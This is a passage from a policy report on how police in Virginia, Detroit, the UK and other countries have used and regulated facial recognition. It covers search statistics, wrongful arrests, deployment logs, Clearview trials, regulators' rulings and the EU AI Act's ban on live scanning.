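| Reason for never considering face recognition | Departments | Share of the 132 |
|---|---|---|
| no money | 67 | 51% |
| simply never thought about it | 57 | 43% |
| not enough staff | 37 | 28% |
| not useful for the department's cases | 22 | 17% |
| other reasons | 11 | 8% |
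| difficulty complying with the state's policy or reporting rules | 8 | 6% |

Another 19 departments had considered it and decided against it, 13 of them for lack of money and one because of the state's policy. So at most nine of the 151 gave the rules as a reason. One of those complained that the legal requirements were "a moving target" and preferred traditional policing. A small-town department saw no need for face recognition because nearly everyone there travels by car and its licence-plate readers work well.

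These answers, mostly about money and lack of interest, closely resemble the ones Oliver and Kugler got in 2020 from chiefs across the country, hardly any of whom faced a legal limit. If departments give similar reasons with and without a law, the law is probably not what keeps most of them from using face search. The state has no figures from before the ban to test this, because reporting was first required by the 2022 law.

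The three admissions are probably an undercount. A department that had searched without posting its figures had a reason not to say so, because it would have been admitting a breach. One of the 151 added that it had "access through partner agencies if the need should arise", though it has no recorded use. The survey went to municipal and campus police and does not seem to have covered sheriffs' offices. Chiefs may also not know what their officers do, as BuzzFeed found when it asked agencies about the Clearview logs. If Virginia's departments recognised their own use as often as those agencies first did, three admissions would imply that four to six departments had used facial recognition.

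Even six is low compared with Oliver and Kugler's survey, in which about 9% of departments had face recognition and had used it. That rate would give 14 departments out of 154, and chance alone would produce three or fewer less than once in a thousand tries. So either Virginia's police use face search less than others did in 2020, or the departments that use it are much less willing to admit it where the law makes them publish every search.

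Nobody will get a long series of reports from which to find out. The duty to publish expired on 1 July 2026, and since it had yielded no data, the state offered no recommendations on training, accuracy or storage. Of the 132 departments that had never considered face recognition, 26 thought they might within two years, some of them if it came with the video system they already had. (The summary of the state's report gives the number who would not as 132, but the detailed table gives 106.)

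### Detroit: from 139 searches to nine

Detroit's police bought facial recognition software from DataWorks Plus in 2017 for $1 million and used it without a policy for nearly two years. Amid public criticism, the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department, approved a policy that took effect on 19 September 2019, according to the department's manual. It limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, banned live scanning and use on phones, and treated a match as a lead that could never be the sole basis for an arrest. Officers could be fired for breaking the rules. The policy also required weekly reports to the board, which is why Detroit's use of the software is better documented than almost any other city's.

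According to a March 2024 presentation by the department, an investigator who wants a search under these rules sends a request to the Crime Intelligence Unit. An analyst there checks that the case qualifies, runs the photo against the state police's collection of mugshots and compares the candidates. If one looks right, a second analyst and then a supervisor must review the result before the investigator receives a lead.

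| Year | Searches | Share with a possible match | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | 60% | BridgeDetroit |
| 2021 | 139 | 68% | Detroit Police Department |
| 2022 | perhaps 120 | not published | estimate |
| 2023 | 100 | 40%, to mid-October | Biometric Update; Detroit Police Department |
| 2024 | 28 | not published | BridgeDetroit |
| 2025 | 9 | 11% | Detroit Police Department |
| 2026, to 15 February | 0 | none | Detroit Police Department |

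The 2021 total comes from the Detroit Police Department's *Annual Report on Facial Recognition, 2021* (2022), which lists 95 searches with a possible match and 44 without. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* gives 136 for that year and 100 for 2023. The 2022 estimate relies on a New York Times report, summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Detroit Police Department faces lawsuits over its use of facial recognition technology* (2023), that the department averaged about 125 searches a year. If that average covers 2020 to 2022, the 2022 figure is about 121. The totals probably count photographs, not cases. Detroit was never a heavy user, and in a 2021 presentation Commissioner Willie Burton put the year so far at 90 photographs in 69 cases, or 0.9% of the city's violent incidents.

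The Detroit Police Department told BridgeDetroit that its use of facial recognition began to fall in 2024, and credited the rules it adopted that August after settling a lawsuit. Its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2023) suggests that the fall began earlier. The department had run 92 searches by 15 October 2023, only one of them in October, so it ran 91 in the first nine months, or about ten a month. The total for 2023 was 100, which leaves nine for the last quarter, or three a month, compared with a little over two a month in 2024. The 2023 total may be rounded, but nine searches in 2025 were a 91% drop from it, so it cannot be far from 100, and the rate in late 2023 was at most about five a month.

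So the steepest fall came about ten months before the settlement's rules, just after the department began in August 2023 to require written approval from two commanding officers before any arrest or warrant request that started from a face match. Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit over a wrongful arrest was in the news that same month, and detectives may have stopped asking for searches because of the attention as much as the paperwork. The effects of the two can't be separated. The rate was already low when the settlement's rules came, and the number fell again, by two-thirds, between 2024 and 2025.

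The share of searches that gave a lead fell as well, from 68% to 40% and then to one in nine. Stricter vetting should have raised that share if it had only removed weak requests. Analysts may have become more reluctant to call anything a match, or detectives may now use face search only when everything else has failed, but with nine searches in a year it is hard to tell. All nine people whom police searched for in 2025 were Black men, according to the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025), which covers the year to 28 December. The department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) shows no searches that year up to 15 February.

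The city paid a total of $2,373,084 for the technology. It has paid nothing since 2022 because its analysts search through the state police's system, so using its contracts to date the end of use would give a date several years too early.

### What the wrongful arrests changed

Detroit has faced lawsuits over three mistaken identifications. In the best known, the software returned Robert Williams as a possible match for a man who had stolen from a Shinola shop in 2018. Police showed six photographs to a shop employee who had not been there during the theft, and who picked out Williams. Officers arrested him in 2020, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*.

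When police arrested Williams, Detroit's policy already barred arrests based on a match alone, but the employee's choice of his photograph from a line-up counted as further evidence. That choice depended on the match, which had determined whose photograph went into the line-up. Police arrested Woodruff under the same policy in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. Seven states still rely on a rule against arresting on a match alone.

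Under the 2024 settlement, police must have independent evidence linking a person to the crime before showing that person's photograph to a witness. They may not use the same photo that the software returned or tell the witness about the match, and defendants must be told about the search. A lead that cannot go straight to a line-up is much less useful to a detective, which may be a large part of why so few detectives now request searches. The settlement also required an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. A spokesperson said the audit was finished but could not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary.

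The arrests alone did not bring the rules. WCMU's *Use of facial recognition approved by City of Detroit* (2020) reported that the city council renewed the software contract in September 2020, when at least two wrongful arrests were public. The ACLU sued on Williams's behalf in 2021, and the case settled three years later. The police department tightened its policy within six months of Woodruff's arrest, by which time it faced three lawsuits.

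Elsewhere, arrests have mostly led to complaints and not yet to rules. The ACLU knows of at least 14 people in the US whom police wrongfully arrested after a false match. The ACLU of Georgia names seven, arrested between February 2023 and August 2025 by police in Michigan, Nevada, Florida, Arizona, New York and North Dakota. None of these states is among the fifteen with a limit, but this is only weak evidence that the laws work. About a quarter of Americans live in the fifteen states, so if seven cases were spread at random across the population, all seven would fall outside those states roughly one time in seven. In one of the two Florida cases, police had relied on Pinellas County's system, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*.

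Maryland has a facial recognition law, and in April 2026 the ACLU complained about police in three of the state's counties. They had charged Kimberlee Williams, who had no ties to Maryland and was in Oklahoma at the time of the crimes. According to its *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*, the ACLU wants reforms that include a ban on relying on searches run by other organisations. Detroit's strict rules apply to its own analysts and requests, and a department that gets a name from elsewhere may never see how the search was done.

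### Searches after a ban

MacMillan (2024), a Washington Post reporter, found in police documents that officers in Austin and San Francisco had repeatedly asked neighbouring forces to run suspects' photographs through facial recognition, despite their cities' bans. San Francisco's police had made five such requests since 2019 without getting a match, while Austin's had made at least 13 since 2020 with more success, according to FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help*. San Francisco's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, said, "Police are using it but not saying they are using it", quoted in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do*. San Francisco's ordinance also covers information obtained from face recognition, so asking another force for a match was probably no more lawful than running the search.

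Other officers used commercial software directly. Some in Alameda kept running Clearview searches after the council's vote, and some in Raleigh, North Carolina, went back to free trials after their department stopped using the product. Pittsburgh officers used Clearview over the course of a year, including during the Black Lives Matter protests of summer 2020. PublicSource, a local news organisation, found that this use broke police policy and, in some later cases, a new city law.

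Yet some bans seem to have held. Open Vallejo (2021) reported that police in San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley do not appear in BuzzFeed's Clearview data, which run to February 2020, though officers in nearby Vallejo had secretly tried the app. San Francisco and Oakland had voted for their bans by mid-July 2019, just as Clearview's free trials began to spread widely. Alameda voted in December, after one of its officers had been corresponding with the company for months. Four cities are too few to prove anything, but the pattern suggests that bans work better when they come before officers have the tool.

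It is unclear how much of the missing use has simply moved to other agencies. Few requests are on record. San Francisco's five come to about one a year, while Detroit, a somewhat smaller city, ran 115 searches in 2020 alone. Even if San Francisco's true yearly number were ten times higher, it would still be less than a tenth of Detroit's. But reporters can find only the requests that somebody wrote down, and a phone call between detectives who know each other may leave no record.

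Detroit allows a rough calculation of how much hidden use it would take to cancel the recorded fall. If $S_0$ is the number of searches before the rules, $S_1$ the recorded number afterwards and $h$ the number of searches that no report shows, the true reduction is

$$F=1-\frac{S_1+h}{S_0}.$$

Detroit's recorded searches fell from 139 in 2021 to nine in 2025, a 94% reduction if none went unreported. For the true reduction to be only 50%, officers would have to be running about 60 unreported searches a year, more than one a week, in a department where misuse can mean dismissal. That is possible, but it would have to be routine. A drop in violent crime could explain some of the fall, but far less than nine-tenths of it. So Detroit's figures are fairly strong evidence that detailed rules with named approvers and weekly reports reduce use. Virginia's figures are much weaker evidence because the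 three departments that admitted using face search were all missing from the official returns.

The Michigan State Police should have the records needed to check Detroit's count, because the Detroit department says its reports include the searches that the state police run for it. When BridgeDetroit asked for the numbers from 2020 to 2026, the state police quoted a price of $1,000. The site narrowed its request and was still waiting for an answer when it published its story.

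## The United Kingdom: police deployment records and the timing of a statute

British police have scanned crowds with live facial recognition since 2015, but Parliament has not passed a law specifically governing it. Even so, the public records are more detailed than almost anything American police publish. For each deployment, London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) publishes the place, duration, watchlist size, alerts, false alerts, arrests and an estimate of the faces seen. The Met ran three operational deployments in 2020 and 295 in the first nine and a half months of 2026.

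### Trials, a review and a court ruling

Leicestershire Police made the first UK deployment of facial recognition at the Download music festival in 2015. The force scanned 90,000 faces and compared them with a database of suspects from across Europe, according to EFF, an American digital rights group. Fourteen months later, the Metropolitan Police used the technology at the Notting Hill Carnival, the first of its ten test deployments between 2016 and 2019, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*.

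As early as 2017 Paul Wiles, then the government's biometrics commissioner, warned that custody photos of uneven quality could lead to "false intelligence or wrongful allegations". In February 2018 a committee of the London Assembly, which scrutinises the mayor, asked him to consider suspending the tests until there was a clear legal framework. A House of Commons committee said in 2018 and 2019 that police should stop until there was legislation. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) collects these and later warnings. Zoë Garbett is a Green Party member of the Assembly who wants the Met to give up the technology, but most of the report's figures come from the force or the mayor.

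The Met had invited two researchers from Essex University, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, to watch its tests. Their July 2019 review concluded that, without explicit authorisation in law, a court might very well find live deployments unlawful. Seven months later, on 11 February 2020, the Met began operational use outside a shopping centre in Stratford, east London.

A court was by then considering the same question in Wales. South Wales Police had started live scanning at the Champions League final in Cardiff in 2017, and Ed Bridges, a former Cardiff councillor backed by the civil rights group Liberty, had sued. As Williams (2025) reports in *How effective has facial recognition been in south Wales?*, the High Court ruled in 2019 that scanning interfered with privacy but that existing law contained enough safeguards. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the force had not fully complied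 with privacy, data protection and equality law in two of its pilots. The judges objected mainly that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. They also found that the force had done too little to check the software for bias.

The ruling did not ban live scanning. The College of Policing, the professional body for police, responded with national guidance on when forces may use it and whom they may look for. Police could therefore fix the main defect with their profession's own rules, and Parliament did not have to act.

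Parliament had a good chance to legislate between February 2020 and the end of 2023. The Met ran 32 operational deployments in that period, so a statute would have changed very little existing practice. Both an academic review and a court had pointed to the gap in the law.

### London's log

Deployments in London then rose almost eightfold, from 23 in 2023 to 180 in 2024. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) has no totals, but its rows for 6 January to 16 October add up to 2,878 alerts and 1,496 arrests from about 4.65 million faces. The number of people is presumably smaller, because a commuter who passes the cameras on ten days would be counted ten times.

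For 2025, South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports over 3.5 million faces scanned and 1,010 arrests, while Garbett reports 1,130 arrests. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts. South West Londoner puts the false share of that year's alerts at 0.56%, which, combined with the force's count, implies about 2,100 alerts.

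| Period | Deployments | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | 10 tests | | | | | Liberty Investigates |
| 2020 | 3 | | | 87.5% of alerts | | Garbett; South West Londoner |
| 2021 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Garbett |
| 2022 | 6 | | | | | Garbett |
| 2023 | 23 | | | | | Garbett |
| 2024 | 180 | | | | | Garbett |
| 2025 | 231 | over 3.5 million | about 2,100 (implied) | 12 | 1,010 or 1,130 | Garbett; South West Londoner; Metropolitan Police |
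| 2026, to 16 October | 295 | about 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | 1,496 | Metropolitan Police |

At the 2026 pace, the Met would finish the year with about 370 deployments, more than one a day and 60% more than in 2025. Over the August bank holiday weekend, the log lists eight deployments on streets around the Notting Hill Carnival, where the tests had begun ten years earlier. The cameras scanned about 293,000 faces there, leading to 221 alerts, one of them false, and 129 arrests.

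False alerts have become rare. The 2026 log lists 17, or roughly one for every 270,000 faces. It lists about 50 other alerts as true but "unconfirmed", mostly with no outcome, presumably because officers never spoke to the person. If all of those were also false, the false share of alerts would rise from 0.6% to 2.3%. The log also contains clerical errors. For example, the row for Bromley on 29 September has four arrests and seven alerts, none marked true or false.

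The lack of data on misses is a bigger gap. The Met set the same threshold, a similarity score of 0.64, for every deployment in 2026, and the log does not count wanted people who walked past and scored lower. A higher threshold cuts false alerts but misses more wanted people, so a low false alert rate is good for passers-by but does not measure how well the system finds suspects.

Nor are the mistakes spread evenly. In the year to September 2025 there were ten false alerts, and eight were for Black people. In BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the Met calls the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on the share $p$ of Black people among those scanned. If each false alert were equally likely to hit anyone, the chance of eight or more in ten would be

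$$P=\sum_{k=8}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}.$$

With $p$ at 13.5%, the Black share of London's population in the 2021 census, $P$ is about four in a million. With $p$ at 40%, $P$ is about 1%, and it passes the usual 5% mark only when roughly half of the people scanned are Black. The Met does favour areas with fewer white residents than the London average, which had 145 of the 231 deployments in 2025. But the Black share of people scanned would have to be very high for the imbalance to look like chance. Biased software is one possible cause, but a watchlist with many Black people on it would also produce more false matches for Black passers-by.

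Officers do not always arrest people they stop after a correct alert. Garbett counts 925 people in 2025 whom officers stopped without taking further action, nearly as many as they arrested. Officers do not have to give them a record of the stop. One mistaken stop, in February 2024, led to a lawsuit. Officers outside London Bridge station held Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with an anti-knife-crime group, for 30 minutes, until he showed a photo of his passport.

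The watchlists have also kept growing, from 16,843 faces on 6 January 2026 to 18,561 on 16 October. Police policy is to build a separate list for each deployment, but on 15 October the lists for Marble Arch and Croydon, about ten miles apart, held 18,525 and 18,527 faces. The Met seems to reuse a single list across London with small changes, as Garbett also suspects.

### South Wales and the other forces

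South Wales Police had a much worse start. At the 2017 final, its system produced 2,632 alerts, and officers made one arrest. Police data class 173 of the alerts as correct and 2,554 as incorrect. Those two numbers add up to more than 2,632, so one of the three is probably wrong. Depending on which, between 93% and 97% of the alerts were false.

| Period | False alerts | Times officers acted on a false alert | Source |
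|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Champions League final | 2,554 | 5 | Williams |
| 2018 | 88 | 21 | Williams |
| 2019 | 59 | 21 | Williams |
| August 2019 to August 2025 | 0 | 0 | Wales247 |

The last row comes from the news site Wales247, which also reports that South Wales Police ran more than 80 deployments in those six years. By August 2025 the force had passed 150 deployments and made 93 arrests from them. The Met makes 93 arrests in about 18 days at its 2026 rate. Facial recognition had cost South Wales Police £3.5 million by the end of 2024, or about £38,000 per arrest. The force spent a third of the £3.5 million in 2017. The true cost of live scanning is probably lower, because the total may also cover the force's searches of stored photos and its phone app.

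By September 2025, ten of the 43 police forces in England and Wales had used live facial recognition. *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025) takes that number from the consultancy Leapwise, which gathered deployment data from every force. Leapwise counted 613 deployments and 13.3 million faces since 2015, and 463 of the deployments were in 2024 and 2025. London accounts for most of those. *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the number of faces scanned had doubled in a year to nearly 5 million.

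The logs cover only live scans. According to Liberty, every police force in the country now uses some form of facial recognition, so about three-quarters of the forces in England and Wales must rely on retrospective search or phone apps. Wilding and Boffey found that officials also wanted to make it easier for police to run retrospective searches on passport and immigration photographs. Like American licence galleries, those collections include photographs of millions of people whom police have never arrested. A forecaster who measured British face search by the live deployment logs would therefore count only the ten forces that have used live scans and miss the more widespread use of retrospective search.

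Police logs do not cover facial recognition by other bodies. Hammersmith and Fulham, a London borough, said in September 2025 that it was adding live recognition to twenty of its own street cameras. The government data release *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* describes a deployment at Holyhead, a Welsh ferry port, where a camera scanned 2,038 faces from ten sailings over three days and raised no alerts.

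### Tests and audits

The Court of Appeal's criticism about bias made testing a priority. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the algorithms that the Met and South Wales Police use. According to a 2023 Home Office fact sheet quoted by Williams, the tests found the algorithms very accurate, with no statistically significant differences by gender or ethnicity "at the settings the police use". A test at one threshold does not show how an algorithm performs at a lower one, and no statute sets the threshold that forces must use.

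The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, audited South Wales Police and neighbouring Gwent Police in August 2025. Both forces agreed to the audit, according to the ICO's *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report* (2025). Peters reports in *Watchdog gives high marks to South Wales Police over facial recognition use* that live and retrospective search both received a "high" assurance rating. The auditors found clear rules, lawfully obtained watchlist images and privacy checks before deployments. South Wales Police had spent five years fixing its practices after losing the Bridges case, so it was probably among the best prepared forces in the country.

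A year later, in August 2026, the regulator was less satisfied with police as a whole. It called on forces that use facial recognition to follow its recommendations and manage data better (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, has also seen practice differ between forces at recent deployments. The good marks for South Wales are therefore weak evidence about other forces, some of which started using facial recognition only recently.

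### Consultation while the cameras multiplied

The government's consultation on a new legal framework ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. In the ministerial statement that launched it, *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (UK Parliament, 2025), the government called the technology powerful and effective and said it wanted to support its adoption with a clearer legal framework. The government had already decided that police should keep using the technology when it asked what rules they should follow.

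In January 2026, while the consultation was still open, the government promised 40 new vans with live facial recognition for town centres across England and Wales in a white paper on police reform. The Home Office, the interior ministry, later said an £11 million investment would triple the number of vans. If that investment covers the same 40 vans, forces had about 20 before.

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met tested fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. It mounted them on lampposts, switched them on for operations and watched the feeds remotely while officers waited in the street. More than 470,000 people walked past and officers made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports that crime in the area fell by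 10.5% from the same months a year earlier. Without a similar area that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of that fall the cameras caused. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force did not release its full evaluation.

*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the rail police spent £320,000 on a trial on London's railways, which scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. The Croydon trial scanned a similar number of people, so its very different results were probably due to the watchlists or to who was passing the cameras. Croydon's results are therefore a poor basis for predicting what cameras would do elsewhere.

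The Met expanded its use of facial recognition before the government responded to the consultation. By June 2026 it planned to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Its log lists 18 more deployments on North End, Croydon, between April and mid-October, but does not record whether they used vans or lampposts. Between the close of the consultation and 16 October it ran 262 deployments across London, more than in the whole of 2025. The Home Office took almost 38 weeks to respond, after saying it would do so within 12.

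### What the government promised

The government responded on 4 November 2026. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises a specific law under which police use must be "intelligence led and proportionate", so that officers scan only where they believe wanted people could be present. An independent watchdog will advise on standards and check compliance. If a force breaks the rules, the watchdog will be able to ask a court for an injunction to stop it from using the technology, though the Home Office expects this only in extreme cases. Police will have to use technology that has passed rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A legal code of practice will set detailed rules for all forces, and a separate code will cover shops and other businesses.

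The formal response, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), extends the plan to other public bodies and similar technologies. The plan would also merge the existing oversight roles into the new watchdog. Webster, who holds one of those roles, welcomed the merger because he thinks the current set of regulators is cluttered.

How much the law will change depends on details the government has not published. The Met already describes its deployments as intelligence-led, and most take place in "crime hotspots", areas of 300 to 500 metres where crime or its growth is in the worst quarter locally. If a hotspot location is enough reason to believe that wanted people could be present, the new test would permit nearly every deployment in the log. If officers had to give a reason for each name, the Met could not use the same watchlist of 18,500 faces in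 both Marble Arch and Croydon. The effect of the watchdog's power is also uncertain, because the watchdog would need an injunction from a judge to stop a force and would probably seek one rarely.

None of this is law yet. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), dated 17 November, Webster was still waiting for ministers to introduce the Police Reform Bill in Parliament. He asked which safeguards would go into the bill and which into the code, how the government would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The choice between bill and code matters most for how long the rules last, since ministers can usually rewrite a code more easily than an Act.

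The bill would cover England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). Scotland already has its own biometrics commissioner and a biometrics code of practice for police, which the ICO (2026) cites in its answer to the consultation. The Home Office is now promising a similar code for England and Wales.

### Did deployment settle the question first?

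Ministers and police say that existing law has always covered live facial recognition. In 2024 the Home Secretary told Parliament that data protection, equality and human rights legislation governed its use, along with police guidance. The Home Office's consultation paper of December 2025 describes the legal basis as a "patchwork" of common law and those statutes, and presents the new law as a way to make the rules clearer. The courts partly support this account. Bridges won his case under existing law in 2020, and in 2026 the High Court ruled that the Met was using live facial recognition lawfully.

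Critics respond that a general law can be used against a badly run deployment but does not settle how much scanning a country should allow. StopWatch, a group that campaigns on stop and search, argues that police have repeatedly introduced biometric surveillance first and looked for the legal justification later. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) makes a similar point about police and businesses, and the group has urged the Met to halt deployments until Parliament legislates.

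The critics are right about the order of events, and the government's own papers support them. The Home Office's *Options assessment* begins its case for a new law with the Bridges appeal ruling, which was more than five years old when the consultation opened. In that time the Met went from three deployments a year to 231 and the government ordered facial recognition vans, but Parliament never voted to approve or limit any of it.

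Local votes did not stop live scanning either. Newham's council asked in January 2023 for an end to it in the borough, and the Met had scanned there 31 more times by February 2026. Islington's council passed a similar motion in July 2024. Garbett counts four deployments in the borough from 2020 to 2025, and the 2026 log has at least seven. American councils that banned face search could instruct their own police departments, but English forces are operationally independent, and the mayor of London says the decision to deploy belongs to the Met. That leaves Parliament and the courts to restrict deployments, and the courts can only apply existing law.

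The critics' stronger claim, that deployment has already determined what the law will say, is harder to establish. Parliament could still write a narrow test, and Webster's unanswered questions allow for one. But while a narrow test in 2022 would have deprived the Met of six deployments, one now would deprive police of a fleet of new vans and a method that produced about 1,500 arrests in London in under ten months.

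## Other countries: Clearview trials, national systems and regulators' rulings

By February 2020, staff at 88 public bodies in 24 countries outside the United States had run nearly 14,000 searches on Clearview. BuzzFeed News' *Clearview AI Offered Free Trials To Police Around The World* (2021) took these figures from the same leaked logs as its American count. Several of the countries already had a privacy regulator with power over the police, and four of those regulators ruled against a police force within about two years of its first search. The European Union then banned most live facial recognition before most forces had started using it. In India, Brazil and China, governments bought systems for whole cities or states, and outsiders know much less about how police use them.

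### Clearview abroad

The 88 foreign public bodies in the logs were about 5% of all the public bodies and ran about 4% of the searches. They averaged about 160 searches each, compared with 190 for American agencies. Canada had 41 of them, and Toronto's police alone ran more than 3,400 searches, a quarter of the foreign total. The other 47 averaged about two per country. The earlier figure of 27 countries from BuzzFeed News included the US and private companies, so two foreign countries probably had only company users.

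A small police force could run almost as many searches as a large one. Officers in Timmins, an Ontario city of 41,000 people, ran more than 120, while London's Metropolitan Police ran about 150. Britain's National Crime Agency ran over 500 and Australia's Queensland police over 1,000.

Clearview seems to have spread across much of Europe through a police conference. In October 2019 officers from 21 countries and Interpol spent two weeks at Europol, the EU's police agency in The Hague, trying to identify victims in child abuse images. Participants from outside Europol presented Clearview there. Swedish and Finnish police traced their use to a Europol event. Finland's National Bureau of Investigation told the country's data protection ombudsman that somebody had recommended Clearview at the event, while Europol said it had not endorsed the tool. As with the CrimeDex alert in the US, the tip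 came from people officers already trusted.

Senior officials often did not know that their staff were using Clearview. Sweden's police authority said it had neither known of the use nor approved it. A detective in Niagara, Ontario, ran more than 650 searches on a free trial without telling senior officers. The Finnish bureau and Saskatchewan's public prosecutors both denied using Clearview, then checked and found that their staff had run nearly 120 and more than 70 searches respectively. France's interior ministry said it had no information, though more than 400 searches in the logs are attributed to people associated with it. All nine Brazilian agencies in the logs, with over 1,250 searches between them, declined to comment or did not reply.

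Clearview sent police in Victoria, Australia, the same kind of e-mails it sent American officers, and at least six signed up between November 2019 and March 2020, according to IAPP's *Clearview AI pushes further police adoption in Australia*. The logs, which stop in February 2020, show just over ten searches there, so signing up did not always lead to much use.

### What the regulators did

By August 2021, regulators in Canada, France, Sweden, Australia, the UK and Finland had opened investigations into public agencies' use of Clearview. Four of these had led to findings against a named police force by the end of that year.

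| Police force | First known use | When it became public | Ruling against the force | Months from first use to ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Canadian Mounted Police | October 2019 | February 2020 | June 2021 | 20 |
| Swedish Police Authority | October 2019 | early 2020 | February 2021 | 16 |
| Finland's National Bureau of Investigation | October 2019 at the earliest | spring 2021 | September 2021 | up to 23 |
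| Australian Federal Police | December 2019 | early 2020 | November 2021 | almost 24 |

In Canada, federal and provincial privacy commissioners began investigating Clearview in February 2020 and found a year later that it had broken privacy law. In June 2021 the federal commissioner found that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had also broken the law by using Clearview's unlawfully built database, which the force disputed. The force, one of the very few foreign customers that paid, said it had used Clearview in 15 cases of online child sexual exploitation and rescued two children. The logs record more than 450 searches, so officers either ran about 30 per case or did much of their searching for other purposes.

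Sweden's regulator fined the police the equivalent of $290,000. Finland's National Bureau of Investigation reported itself after BuzzFeed asked questions, and the ombudsman's office reprimanded the police about five months later. Australia's regulator faulted the federal police for skipping a privacy assessment before their trial, which ran from 2 December 2019 to 22 January 2020.

All four forces had stopped the searches before these rulings came out. The Australian trial ended four days after The New York Times exposed Clearview. The Mounted Police lost access when Clearview left Canada in July 2020, five months into the commissioners' investigation. The Niagara police ended the detective's trial after the privacy commissioner raised concerns. The start of an investigation therefore did more to stop the searches than its result did, and a forecaster who dates the effect of oversight from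 the ruling will put it about a year too late.

Countries that already had a regulator acted sooner than places that needed a new statute. The four rulings came 16 to 24 months after first use. Washington's state law took 41 months even counting only from the Georgetown investigation, and the UK still has no statute more than six years after the Bridges ruling. But the regulators had an easier job, because they had to decide only whether one finished trial broke an existing general law, while a legislature has to decide what police may do from then on. New Jersey's attorney general, who also had existing powers and only one product to consider, took six days.

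Having a regulator did not guarantee action either. Every EU country had one, under broadly the same law. In June 2020 the European Data Protection Board, where the national regulators meet, advised that police use of Clearview would probably not be consistent with EU law. Yet by August 2021 only three EU countries were investigating their own agencies. Italy's state police had run more than 130 searches, and some officers from Belgium and Spain also seem to have used Clearview after the Europol event. Regulators could not investigate trials they did not know about, and most learned of these trials from journalists.

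Other authorities acted against Clearview itself instead. Hamburg's regulator ordered it in January 2021 to delete one complainant's data, and BuzzFeed News reported that authorities in Australia and France later ordered it to delete data and that the UK provisionally fined it $23 million. The final British fine, issued in May 2022, was £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned it the next year because it thought the regulator lacked jurisdiction over a foreign company serving foreign police, and a higher tribunal reversed that decision only in October 2025. Regulators could discipline their own police much more quickly than they could discipline Clearview, which is based in New York.

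### Europe's ban on live recognition

Until 2025, police use of face recognition in the EU came mainly under data protection law. In 2021 the Data Protection Board called for a general ban on recognising people in public by their faces, voices or other features. By 2023 it had softened its position, and in its guidelines it told each country to provide a legal basis for police use, according to Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing*. A 2021 study for the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament had already counted eleven member states whose police ran retrospective searches.

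The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans took effect on 2 February 2025. One covers police use of live facial recognition in places open to the public, which the Act calls "real-time remote biometric identification". Another, according to Biometric Update's *EU publishes rollout schedule for AI Act*, covers building face databases by untargeted scraping of the web or camera footage. Clearview built its gallery this way, but the wording leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers an officer who only searches a gallery someone else built.

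The ban on live use has three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and particular victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking. They may use it against an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to locate or identify suspects and convicted people, but according to Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, only for offences that are on a list of 16 and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. Since countries define and punish offences differently, the last exception can be wider in one member state than in another.

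Police also need permission for each use from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. In an emergency they can start without permission but must apply for it within 24 hours. They must notify the national data protection authority of each use. The exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law allowing them, and that law may allow less than the Act does. Prighter reproduces the same provisions.

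Police in the EU needed a law before they could scan a crowd, whereas police in London started without one and may get one later. If legislatures do nothing, scanning can continue in Britain but can't start in the EU.

The exceptions exist because governments pushed for them. An investigation summarised in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* found that France led a campaign to weaken the ban, with support from Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria. At least two of those countries have since passed laws to use the exceptions.

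### Sweden and Italy authorise it

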